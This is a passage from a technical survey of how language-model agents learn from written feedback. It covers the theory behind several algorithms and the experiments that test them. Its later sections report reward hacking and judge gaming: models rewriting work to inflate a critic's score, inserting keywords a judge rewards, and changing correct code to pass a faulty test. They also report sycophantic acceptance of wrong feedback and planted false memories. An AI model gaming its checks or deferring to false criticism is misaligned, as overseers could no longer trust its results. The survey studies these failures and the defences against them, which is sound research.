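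These rewards were numbers, but *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) told models in words whether they had earned a token. Three of four small models did worse than standard bandit algorithms, while Qwen3-4B did far better, choosing the best option 89.2% of the time. The reported totals are hard to believe, though, because Qwen3-4B is said to have earned 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, when the better of two machines was meant to give a token only 65% of the time.

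Models differ greatly in how much they explore. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three environments for 100 steps with no task but to gather information. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average coverage score of 89.5%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-4.1. Training with GRPO on specific tasks lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 28.5% to 18.8%. So the conjecture holds for the greedy rule, and some models behave much like that rule, but we can't assume that every model does so on every task. Strong models may need less help from HELiX than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

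### How well do models revise their hypotheses?

HELiX also depends on the model to drop ideas that the feedback contradicts. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a classic puzzle from psychology. The model sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes another three numbers, learns whether they fit, and repeats this up to 45 times. If the rule is "increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers going up by two", testing 8, 10, 12 can't expose the mistake, because those numbers fit both rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose it, because they fit only the real rule.

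All the models mostly tested numbers that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more tended to find the rule less often. With the basic instructions, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without a thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the models that reason before answering, prompts that encouraged them to test numbers that did not fit their guess raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among the other models, one such prompt raised the average slightly and another lowered it.

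Models can also propose hypotheses that conflict with evidence already in the prompt. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models learn regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, `a(b|c)*` matches an "a" followed by any mixture of b's and c's. After each wrong guess, a program returned strings on which the guess and the true pattern disagreed. The models' new patterns often mislabelled strings they had already seen, so Liu and colleagues added a repair loop that tests each new pattern on all past examples and sends back the errors.

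The table shows how often GPT-oss-120B found the pattern at each depth of nested repetition. Each figure comes from 21 runs, so a single run changes it by about five percentage points.

| Version | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| Counterexamples | 85.7% | 71.4% | 61.9% |
| Counterexamples, best of ten patterns per round | 81.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
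| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 100.0% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| The same without repair | 85.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterexamples brought the largest gain, and the repair loop brought most of the rest. On patterns nested four deep, the full method raised success from 3.2% to 38.1%. It reached 85.7% with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, so better models revise much better. But proposing ten patterns at once and keeping the one that fitted best didn't help. HELiX uses its several hypotheses to choose what to try next, so this isn't a direct test of it. Still, the results suggest that checking each hypothesis against the record, which the prompted HELiX doesn't do, may help more than having more hypotheses.

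Agents can also notice evidence and not use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. On AppWorld, every model came across the solution in more than 90% of runs, but none used it in more than 6.3%. Some agents may have avoided the solution because it looked like cheating, so the low rate of use may not be purely a failure to learn.

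Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, show that explicit hypotheses can work well when a program keeps track of them. In their version of Battleship, the player can also ask yes/no questions, such as whether a ship touches row C. A program samples complete boards that fit the shots so far and weights them by how well they fit the answers. It then picks the question expected to give the most information, ideally one for which the answer is "yes" on half of the boards by weight. When it shoots, it fires at the cell most likely to contain a ship. The program also decides when to ask and when to shoot.

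With this help, the small model Llama-4-Scout raised its targeting score from 0.37 to 0.76 and beat GPT-5 in 67% of matched games, at about 1% of the cost. Better questions alone hardly improved its score, because it couldn't turn the answers into good shots. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from the program's questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest it may already use similar strategies internally.

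These hypotheses fit the assumptions of HELiX's proof much better than three thoughts in a prompt do, because each one is a complete board that a program can check. This is possible in Battleship because the rules define every legal board. Nobody can write a program that lists everything the developers might want `average_order` to do, so the coding agent would have to use a language model to propose possibilities and run tests to rule some out.

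## What other mathematical accounts of learning from language exist?

HELiX compares complete descriptions of a task, which are often impossible to list. Five other lines of theory avoid this problem by giving language a narrower role. Their guarantees look quite different, and each depends mainly on one or two assumptions.

### Testing one requirement at a time

A user's wishes often consist of separate requirements, such as being a comedy, dating from the 1990s and being suitable for children. This makes the search much smaller, because ten attributes with ten possible values each give 10 billion complete descriptions but only 100 individual requirements. Li and colleagues, who ran the Mastermind experiment described earlier, build on this idea in TRACE (Test-and-Refine Algorithm for Constraint Exploration), an algorithm from October 2026.

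The agent starts with a list of $H$ possible requirements, $K$ of which are true. It proposes actions, reads the replies and never sees a reward. A detector checks whether a reply contradicts any requirement the agent is assuming. The agent may also have an extractor, which identifies a requirement that the action broke. If the agent is assuming a film from the 1980s, the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that assumption and gives the right decade. The reply "I wanted a comedy" gives a missing requirement without contradicting the assumption.

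TRACE uses the two tools as follows:

1. It starts with no accepted requirements.
2. It picks a candidate requirement, preferring any that the extractor has named. Otherwise it picks at random.
3. It proposes up to $m$ actions that satisfy the candidate and everything accepted so far.
4. If any reply contradicts these requirements, it drops the candidate for now. If none does, it accepts the candidate permanently.
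5. When the budget runs out, it returns an action that satisfies everything it has accepted.

TRACE tests even the requirements the extractor identifies, because it can't undo a wrong acceptance. If a false requirement has a 20% chance of being contradicted on each proposal, it has only a 3.5% chance of surviving 15 proposals.

The two theorems say how many candidates the agent may have to test to accept every true requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $p$ be the smallest chance that a contradiction also reveals a missing requirement. Without and with named requirements, the numbers are

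$$N = H\ln\frac{2K}{\delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad N = \frac{64}{p}\left(K+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right).$$

The table compares the two cases for 1,000 candidates, 4 of them true, with $p = 0.5$. The averages in the second row are estimates for an agent that rejects every false candidate. The last row uses an assumed 20% chance that each proposal exposes a false requirement.

| | Without names | With names |
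|---|---|---|
| Order of the number of tests ($H$ or $K/p$) | 1,000 | 8 |
| Estimated average number of tests | 1,280 | 12 |
| Tests that guarantee 95% success | 5,076 | 1,073 |
| Proposals that guarantee 95% success | about 315,000 | about 58,000 |

The average is 12 because each true requirement takes about two failed tests before a reply names it, then one more test to confirm it. In practice, names should therefore reduce the number of tests by a factor of about 100 here, although the guarantees differ by a factor of less than five. Because the constant 64 is so large, the guarantee with names is weaker than the one without them when there are fewer than about 210 candidates. In the Mastermind game with 60 rules, the formulas give 288 tests without names and at least 473 with them, far more than the program used in either case.

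Both theorems require a detector that never raises a false alarm and has some minimum chance of exposing a bad requirement. The second also requires an extractor that never names a false requirement, and every false candidate must conflict with the true requirements. This last condition fails if, for example, a user wants a film from the 1990s and doesn't mind which genre. "Comedy" is then a false requirement that many suitable films meet, so the second theorem doesn't apply. The guarantee is also only that the final action meets the requirements, and some films that meet them may be much better than others.

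Li and colleagues tested TRACE on the film task from LLF-Bench, in which the agent suggests three films at a time to a simulated user. With named requirements, TRACE satisfied 73% of 100 users within 20 lists of films and 86% within 60. Prompted agents that received the same named requirements, including versions of Reflexion and Self-Refine, reached at most 42% and 48% under the same limits. Testing the requirements before accepting them mattered a lot. TRACE reached 90% with its default settings, while programs that accepted each named requirement immediately reached at most 23%.

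This is good evidence for the search method, but much weaker evidence about language models. TRACE used no language model in this test, because hand-written rules could interpret the simulated user's templated replies. The prompted agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. When the team used the same model as the detector, the success rate of the version without names fell from 51% to 12%.

The theory assumes that the agent can always produce an action that meets the requirements it has accepted. In a travel-planning experiment, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, often couldn't. TRACE accepted all the requirements in 84% of cases when Qwen3-4B wrote the plans and in 86% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did, but only 16% of Qwen's final plans passed every check, compared with 90% of DeepSeek's.

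### When the teacher describes what the agent did

A reply can be useful without mentioning any mistake. Suppose someone asks a household robot for a cup from the kitchen, and it brings a book from the bedroom. A teacher responds with an instruction that matches what the robot did, "Fetch the book from the bedroom." The robot now knows what to do if anyone asks for the book. This hindsight instruction is much easier to supply than a demonstration, since the teacher doesn't need to know how to control the robot.

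*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) gave the first regret bounds for learning from hindsight instructions. In each round, the agent sees an instruction $x_t$ and a context $s_t$, such as the layout of a house, and produces a response $y_t$. A teacher then describes the response with an instruction drawn from $P(x\mid y_t,s_t)$. The latent reward is $P(x_t\mid y_t,s_t)$, the probability that the teacher would describe the response with the original instruction.

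This reward depends on the teacher's wording as well as on success. If the teacher is equally likely to use any of 100 ways of asking for a cup, even a perfect response gets a reward of only 0.01.

Without further assumptions, hindsight instructions can be as slow to learn from as rewards. Misra and colleagues prove that with $K$ possible responses and $T$ rounds, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some task, the same order as for an ordinary bandit. Their proof uses a teacher with only two instructions, A and B. With 100 responses and 10,000 rounds, for example, the teacher might pick A or B with equal probability for 99 of the responses and pick A 60% of the time for the remaining one. An agent asked for A should give that response, but detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes on the order of 100 tries, so checking every response would use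 up all 10,000 rounds. A robot that makes 20 moves in any of four directions has about a trillion possible responses, so it couldn't try them all.

The way out is to assume that similar responses get similar descriptions. In the low-rank model,

$$P(x\mid y,s) = f(x)^\top g(y,s),$$

where $g$ summarises a response in $d$ numbers and $f$ says how strongly each of them favours an instruction. For example, let $g$ describe a trajectory as 70% "going to the kitchen" and 30% "opening the fridge". If the teacher says "get some milk" for 2% of the first kind and 40% of the second, the probability of that instruction is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40, or about 13%. The agent has to learn only two numbers per instruction, and every trajectory helps it to estimate them.

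LORIL, the algorithm for this model, knows $g$ but not $f$. In each round it does the following:

1. It finds the $f$ that best explains the teacher's past descriptions.
2. For each possible response, it estimates the probability that the teacher would describe it with the current instruction.
3. It adds a bonus to responses whose features it has rarely tried.
4. It gives the response with the highest total and records the teacher's description.

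Ignoring logarithms of $T$, its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of possible functions $f$. The number of responses no longer appears, and the regret grows more slowly with $T$ than HELiX's. However, the improvement requires the agent to know $g$, meaning that it already has a good representation of its own behaviour. Misra and colleagues leave the case of an unknown $g$ to future work. Step 4 is also hard to compute when there are a trillion responses, even though the theorem shows that the agent needn't try them all.

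LORIL's regret averaged 12.3% lower than the next best method's over three runs of an artificial task that fits the low-rank model. It averaged 4.8% lower over five runs of a task that doesn't fit the model, choosing the image that matches an instruction. The other methods used the same descriptions but explored less carefully, so the results are limited evidence of how valuable hindsight instructions are compared with other feedback.

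### Working out what the feedback means

The accounts so far assume that the agent can interpret the words. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its motivating examples include a smart speaker whose user has a private way of showing approval, and a prosthetic arm that receives brain signals. The agent sees a context, acts and gets a signal without being told what it means. It assumes that there is a hidden reward of 1 or 0 behind the signal.

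The agent learns a policy $\pi$ and a decoder $\psi$, which turns each signal into a guess at the reward. It chooses them together, to maximise how much the policy's decoded reward exceeds that of random behaviour. If the signal depends only on the hidden reward, this difference equals

$$\left(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{random}})\right)\left(\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=1]-\mathbb{E}[\psi\mid r=0]\right),$$

where $V$ is the true average reward. The second bracket is the same for every policy. An imperfect decoder therefore shrinks the differences between policies that beat random behaviour, without changing their order.

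A decoder that swaps success and failure is a bigger danger. Suppose there are ten actions, and a user says "zip" after the right one and "zap" after any other. Random behaviour produces "zip" 10% of the time. If the agent takes "zip" to mean success, it can raise that share to 100%, a gain of 90 percentage points. If it takes "zap" to mean success, it can only raise the share of "zap" from 90% to 100%, a gain of 10 points. The larger gain identifies the correct reading. With two actions, both gains are 50 points, and the agent can't tell which reading is right. The theory therefore requires random actions to fail more often than they succeed.

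Sorting the signals into groups doesn't by itself identify which group means success. For example, a user might say one particular word after the right action and choose evenly among nine others after a wrong one. If all ten words are equally common when the agent acts randomly, their frequencies don't reveal which one means success. But a good policy can produce the success word every time, and no policy can produce any other word more than one time in nine.

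Xie and colleagues prove that an algorithm that alternates between random exploration and its best current policy has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, so halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds. In their test, the agent classified handwritten digits. It saw a picture of a one after a correct answer and a picture of a zero after a wrong answer. It reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the reward and 90.6% for one that saw the correct labels.

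*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) gives an example that no algorithm can solve without some assumption about the signal, even though the context, action and signal together determine the reward. But the 2021 theory assumes that the signal does not depend on the action once the reward is fixed, which excludes most of what makes language useful. For example, a critique that mentions line 12 depends on the code, which is the action. The theory fits a user's tone of voice much better than it fits an explanation.

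Later work relaxes the assumption only partly. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows different users to react differently and extends the theory to tasks with many steps. Its decoder relies on the fact that a signal from which the agent can guess its own action is probably a sign of success. For example, if one action in ten is right and the agent acts at random, a sign of success reveals which action it took, while a sign of failure leaves nine possibilities.

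The resulting regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, the same as for HELiX. The reward must come at the end. For a given user, final situation and reward, the signal also can't depend on how the agent got there. Feedback such as "You should have changed the address first" breaks this rule. The designer must supply the reward for any final situation in which all actions are equally good, since feedback can't reveal it.

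### Explanations that rule out bad models

Explanations can also help a model learn from labelled examples, with no trial and error. For instance, someone might explain that the word "delicious" should make a restaurant review more likely to be positive. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam et al., 2023) treats such knowledge as a constraint on how the model's output may change with its input. The learner looks for a model that fits the labels and, on a sample of examples, roughly satisfies the constraint.

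Leaving out the small allowance for checking the limit on a sample, the error of the chosen model $h$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\text{err}(h^*_C) + 2R_n(\mathcal{H}_C) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labelled examples, $\mathcal{H}_C$ is the set of models that respect the explanation, and $h^*_C$ is the best of them. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. A tighter explanation leaves fewer models and lowers the second term. If the explanation is wrong or too strict, it also rules out the best models, which raises the first term.

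For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate the benefit of an explanation that gives the direction of the model's weights to within an angle $\tau$. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the usual bound on the second term falls to about a tenth. Without the explanation, the same reduction would take 100 times as many examples. However, the last term doesn't shrink, and an explanation that precise in 1,000 dimensions already gives most of the answer. For networks with one hidden layer, their bound improves on the standard one only if the tolerance gets smaller as the network grows.

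In experiments on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, the explanations came from simple rules, such as checking for a particular word. The method beat the alternatives for most amounts of labelled data tested. A person or program first has to turn each explanation into a mathematical constraint, because the method doesn't process text explanations directly. This is easy when the explanation points to a word like "delicious", but much harder when it is something like "the tone is condescending".

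### Language as a bonus in a bandit

An agent can also use language to adjust a method that works without it. The system in *CUPID in the Model Zoo* helps a user choose a language model. In each round, the user compares answers from two models and can add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". A separate language model marks every candidate that fits the remark, and each marked candidate gets a bonus. The system adds any bonus to an upper estimate of the candidate's value to the user, and favours the candidates with the highest totals.

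The analysis considers one choice per round. Let $\phi_t(a)$ be the bonus for option $a$, and $a^*$ the best option. The language margin is

$$\kappa_t = \phi_t(a^*) - \max_{a\ne a^*}\phi_t(a).$$

The agent can pick a wrong option only if that option's upper estimate exceeds the true value of $a^*$ by at least $\kappa_t$. Otherwise, $a^*$ would have had the higher sum. The loss in that round is therefore at most $\max(0,\,w_t-\kappa_t)$, where $w_t$ is the width of the chosen option's confidence interval. If the width is 0.5, a helpful margin of 0.3 lowers the maximum loss from 0.5 to 0.2, and a misleading margin of −0.3 raises it to 0.8.

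Every marked candidate gets the same bonus, so the margin $\kappa_t$ is positive, and therefore helpful, only if the best model is the only one marked. If "cheap" fits the best model and five others out of 25, the margin is zero and the theorem guarantees no benefit, although the remark has ruled out 19 models. The bonus also never falls below a fixed minimum, so remarks that misled the agent in every round could add to the bound in proportion to the number of rounds. A further term covers uncertainty about what the user cares about, which the analysis assumes vanishes as the agent learns.

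The experiments suggest that remarks help more than the theorem can explain. They simulated four types of user, with five runs for each. Remarks lowered the average number of rounds for three types, from 4.2 to 2.2, from 3.4 to 2.4 and from 1.6 to 1.0, and left it at 2.0 for the fourth. The system found a suitable model in every run, with or without remarks.

### How the assumptions compare

The accounts that give language the largest role also assume the most about how well the agent can interpret it. Interaction-grounded learning assumes no knowledge of what the feedback means, but recovers only a reward. TRACE can learn much faster from named requirements, but its guarantee requires an extractor that makes no errors. Xu and colleagues likewise rely on a hypothesis verifier to interpret the text. None of these accounts describes how feedback changes a language model's weights, which DistIL's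 guarantees address.

| Account | What the agent observes | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE without names | Whether a reply contradicts the requirements under test | The list contains every true requirement, and the detector gives no false alarms | Meets all requirements after about $H\log K$ tests | Which suitable action is best |
| TRACE with names | The same, plus some of the broken requirements | Also, names are always correct, and false requirements conflict with true ones | Meets all requirements after about $K/p$ tests | Users who leave some attributes open |
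| Hindsight instruction | An instruction that fits what the agent did | Low-rank teacher, known features of responses | Regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ | Criticism, and an efficient way to search all responses |
| Interaction-grounded learning | A signal of unknown meaning | The signal depends only on a hidden reward, and random actions usually fail | Regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or $T^{3/4}$ in the version for many steps | Explanations of what went wrong |
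| Explanation constraints | Labelled examples and limits on the model's behaviour | The limits are roughly right and already in mathematical form | A lower limit on error from the same number of examples, if the limits are tight enough | Trial and error, and interpreting text |
| CUPID | Comparisons and optional remarks | Confidence intervals contain the true values, and uncertainty about the user's aims fades | The regret bound falls by the sum of the language margins | The benefit of remarks that fit several options |

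## What happens when the feedback is wrong or can be gamed?

An agent that acts readily on feedback is also easier to mislead. Suppose a reviewer comments on successive versions of `average_order`, which should return 0 for a new customer. The comments could do harm in four ways:

- Random error: a reviewer who is usually right reports a bug that isn't there.
- Consistent bias: the reviewer always asks for an error message instead of 0, whatever the developers want.
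- Misreading: the reviewer writes "0 is right only for new customers", and the agent concludes that 0 is wrong.
- Gaming: the reviewer approves any function whose comments mention empty lists, so the agent learns to write the comments and leaves out the check.

### How much error the theory tolerates

Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have the lowest penalty on average, so occasional mistakes don't break it. The penalty depends on both the comment and how the agent reads it, so a rare misreading counts as random error and a habitual one as bias.

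Xu and colleagues relax the requirement in an appendix. If the true hypothesis's average penalty can exceed the lowest one by up to $\Delta$, the regret bound gains a term of order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per round. The square root is easiest to understand with a squared penalty, where misjudging the reward by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty. So a bias too small to notice in the penalties can reduce the reward by ten times as much, and more feedback from the same critic won't remove it.

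Even one random error can do permanent damage if the agent trusts every comment completely. Suppose the earlier agent is choosing between fantasy and thrillers for a user who loves fantasy. It recommends a fantasy film, but someone else using the account replies, "I can't stand this." If the agent discards any hypothesis that a comment contradicts, only thrillers remain. It then earns 0.2 instead of 0.9 in every later round, because later complaints cannot restore the discarded hypothesis.

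HELiX guards against this by tolerating some conflict. As a simple version, suppose that each comment counts against one of the two hypotheses, and that the agent discards a hypothesis only when it has $k$ more comments against it than the other has. If each comment is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the rest, the chance of discarding the truth is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^k}.$$

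If a critic is wrong 10% of the time, the agent's chance of error is 10% for $k=1$ and 0.14% for $k=3$. But if a biased critic is wrong about this question 60% of the time, the chance of error rises from 60% for $k=1$ to 98% for $k=10$. Waiting for more comments (a larger $k$) therefore protects the agent from random error but makes the effect of bias worse.

### TRACE with false requirements

TRACE, the algorithm that tests one requirement at a time, treats a requirement named in the feedback as a suggestion to test. Li and colleagues checked how much this helps by replacing some of the requirements named in the film task's feedback with wrong ones of the same kind, such as the wrong decade.

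| Names replaced | TRACE | Best program that accepts names immediately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Only the names were false in this experiment. The contradiction detector still worked from the original replies. Li and colleagues show that, as long as the detector is reliable, false names make TRACE run extra tests but rarely lead it to accept a requirement that rules out every ideal film.

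The theory rules out false alarms, but if the detector raised one on 5% of proposals, a true requirement would pass a test of 15 proposals only 46% of the time. Longer tests catch more false requirements but also reject more true ones.

The simulated users' phrasing could easily be misread. A user who says "The recommendations are not from the 80s" wants films from the 80s, but a reader might assume the opposite. When Li and colleagues explained this convention to the small model Qwen3-4B and had it suggest requirements to test, the share of runs that produced a suitable list at some point rose from 57% to 74%. The same model's poor results as a detector, described earlier, came with a prompt that didn't explain the convention. TRACE tests suggested requirements before using them, but it has no similar check for a detector's verdicts.

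Missing feedback did much less harm than false feedback. By the same measure, TRACE with named requirements succeeded in 93% of runs when half the replies were blank, and in 67% when half the names were false.

### Giving up right answers

Language models don't weigh criticism as carefully as these algorithms do. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones.

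These rates imply a strict limit on false alarms. In the notation used earlier for retries, if a critic objects to every wrong answer and to a share $\alpha$ of right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)f - a\,\alpha\, b.$$

Suppose 80% of a model's initial answers are right and a critic flags every wrong one. If the model fixes 6.4% of the wrong answers flagged ($f$) and breaks 32% of the right answers flagged ($b$), accuracy falls once the critic flags more than 5% of right answers as wrong ($\alpha$).

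How often a model accepts wrong feedback also depends on who is said to have given it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often four models switched from a right answer to a wrong one endorsed by some source, and found rates from 10% for a GPT model to 28% for a Qwen model. Across the four, models switched 41% of the time when the wrong answer was attributed to an expert and 12.5% when it was attributed to a majority. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised the rate of helpful changes only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

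Wrong feedback can lower a model's accuracy even when the model has the facts. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models all the evidence needed to answer a question, along with a wrong hint. When the hint was confident, Nemotron missed 102 questions it had answered correctly without a hint, and correctly answered 18 it had missed. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of the 468 questions that gpt-oss had answered correctly without a hint, it missed 67 when the user insisted. It adopted the user's answer on only 19 of those and declined to answer on 34.

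Coding agents face the same problem when a test is wrong. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) inserted false test results into programming tasks. In one case, a model wrote a correct program, saw it fail a test with the wrong expected output, and changed the program to pass that test. The new program failed most of the hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models did this.

Stronger models may be harder to mislead on problems they can solve. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a misconception and gave them feedback that was sometimes irrelevant. The stronger models nearly always produced the correct solution regardless of the feedback, apparently by solving the problem from scratch, but a model that can do this has little need of feedback.

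### Critics that find the wrong faults

It is hard to measure how often critics raise false alarms, because a comment that no human made may still be right. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) found that AI reviewers made an average of 29 extra comments per paper, but cautioned that these weren't necessarily wrong.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones on a task where the critic picks the better of two replies. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human's main points. When the models picked the right reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed about 26% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was flawed 34% of the time. In one example, a critic objected that "I'm so sorry to hear" was too sombre for a message to a friend who had lost his job. Some of the critiques counted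 as flawed may have made valid points that the human left out. A critique could also be flawed because it missed the real fault, so these figures are not false-alarm rates.

A second model isn't necessarily a good check on the first. When GPT-5-mini judged whether each of 49 hand-labelled critiques was sound, it was right only 49% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 86% when it could compare each critique with a human one.

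### False lessons in memory

A wrong critique does more damage if the agent saves it. Tayal and colleagues add that correct lessons can go out of date and that an attacker can plant false ones. The Web of Lies prompt described earlier was kept because it raised the score, even though it included the false rule that the puzzles always have definite answers.

An agent that keeps every lesson it reads can learn everything it needs and still fail, as one of Li and colleagues' simpler programs did. When half of the names were false, the program collected all the true requirements in 90% of runs but found a suitable list of films in only 7%, because it couldn't tell the true requirements from the false ones stored beside them.

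*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) presents 105 scenarios in which biased memories change how an agent uses its tools. A model judge rated the change from 1 to 5. First drafts averaged 1.86, and one round of rewriting to strengthen the effect raised the average to 3.37. Memories can therefore distort an agent's behaviour, but scenarios selected for a strong effect don't show how often ordinary memories do so.

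More experience doesn't necessarily correct a false belief. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), models kept a wrong judgement even as their learning stabilized. Comparing the judgement with outside evidence exposed the error, and retraining on relevant evidence could correct it. The experiments concerned beliefs in a model's weights, but an agent could also check a saved lesson by testing it on a task whose outcome doesn't depend on the lesson.

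### When the critic's score rises and the work doesn't improve

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a measure of success. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed that it can happen without training. They had one model play both author and judge for 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three paid annotators then graded each version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

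With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the annotators', so the inflation came from the conversation and not from how the model scores essays in general. When author and judge saw different amounts of the history, the gap between the judge's and annotators' scores was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the annotators' scores improved in the later rounds.

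The same concern applies to newer models doing professional work. In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol draft patents and revise them for four rounds. When the model revised using critiques from a model judge, the average score the judge gave rose from 5.43 to 6.71. When the model was only asked to improve the draft, the score rose to 6.33, which is about 70% of the gain with critiques.

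A patent attorney also scored 22 drafts. The attorney and the judge largely agreed on which drafts had better figures (a correlation of 0.83), but hardly at all on the strength of the legal claims (0.10) or on how well the draft would survive an examiner's objections (0.04). Overall, the judge scored the drafts 1.85 points higher than the attorney did. A rising score from this judge is therefore weak evidence of improvement in those last two qualities, which clients pay for, though the revisions may still have been useful.

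Training against a judge can widen the gap much further. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics, with the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, no such gap opened.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the models from reasoning step by step. When a model was allowed to reason this way and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 9 points. Gaming is therefore most dangerous on hard tasks, where people are also most likely to want a critic's help. The judges gave only verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether detailed critiques would have reduced the problem.

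*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a crude form of gaming, in which a prompt optimiser found keywords its judge rewarded and made the agent open every explanation with them. The judge had agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) found that revising research papers in response to an AI reviewer raised the reviewer's average score from 5.37 to 6.53 for the best version of each paper. A second AI reviewer's scores also rose, which the paper takes as evidence of real improvement. Zhou's results weaken that argument because they suggest that models may agree only because they miss the same errors. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced, even though all three judges had to agree.

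### Supervising an agent by correcting it

A person who corrects an agent in words is also a critic, with similar weaknesses. If a senior developer wrongly says that new customers should be left out of the report, the agent will probably comply, and this will look like success. The result for "expert" sources suggests that agents may be least likely to challenge the people whose mistakes matter most. Zhou also cites earlier work in which training on human approval taught models to mislead human evaluators. A supervisor therefore needs to check the agent's work against something the agent isn't revising it to satisfy, such as the shop's accounts.

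The best reply to these worries is that people can read and dispute written feedback, while a score of 0.3 contains nothing to dispute. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested a version of this claim in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* by running the prompt optimiser GEPA on three tasks with flawed scoring. In one, the score rewarded the model for encouraging delusions, but only in users who trusted AI uncritically.

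When the resulting prompts led to frequent reward hacking, they often contained plain-language descriptions of the trick. The trick appeared less often in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Deleting the offending lines from the prompts, an edit that can't be made to a model's weights, reduced the reward hacking and improved performance on the intended goal.

The conditions were favourable, though. In most runs, the optimiser had instructions to look for such tricks. The model that edited the prompts had information about which trick to remove. The tricks were also simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, which made them hard to spot in the trained models.

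Explanations can also make wrong feedback more persuasive. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a model on questions where advice had a good chance of changing the answer. The model lost 5.2% of its right answers without any advice, 27.6% when a note named a wrong answer without explaining it, and 40.2% when the note included a false explanation. A supervisor can inspect the reasons, but the agent may accept them before anyone checks them.

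### Which defences work?

The same experiment tested a simple defence, which was to show the model its earlier reasoning before it read the note.

| What the model saw | Right answers lost to a wrong note | Wrong answers fixed by a correct note |
|---|---|---|
| Note only | 27.6% | 80.2% |
| Its own reasoning, then the note | 1.9% | 23.3% |
| Its own reasoning, then a note with an explanation | 20.5% | 71.4% |

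The reasoning protected both right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation restored most of the useful corrections, but also much of the harm. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in to pressure can similarly make it worse at changing its mind when it gets new evidence. Tests of such a defence should therefore include both correct and wrong criticism.

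Another option is to train models on faulty feedback. Chen and colleagues added false test results to their models' training records. The models became better at keeping correct programs, though the researchers call the remaining problem "non-negligible". Training can also improve the critic. Wang and colleagues rewarded critics both for picking the better reply and for matching the main points of human critiques. In both models they tested, this worked better than rewarding the choice alone.

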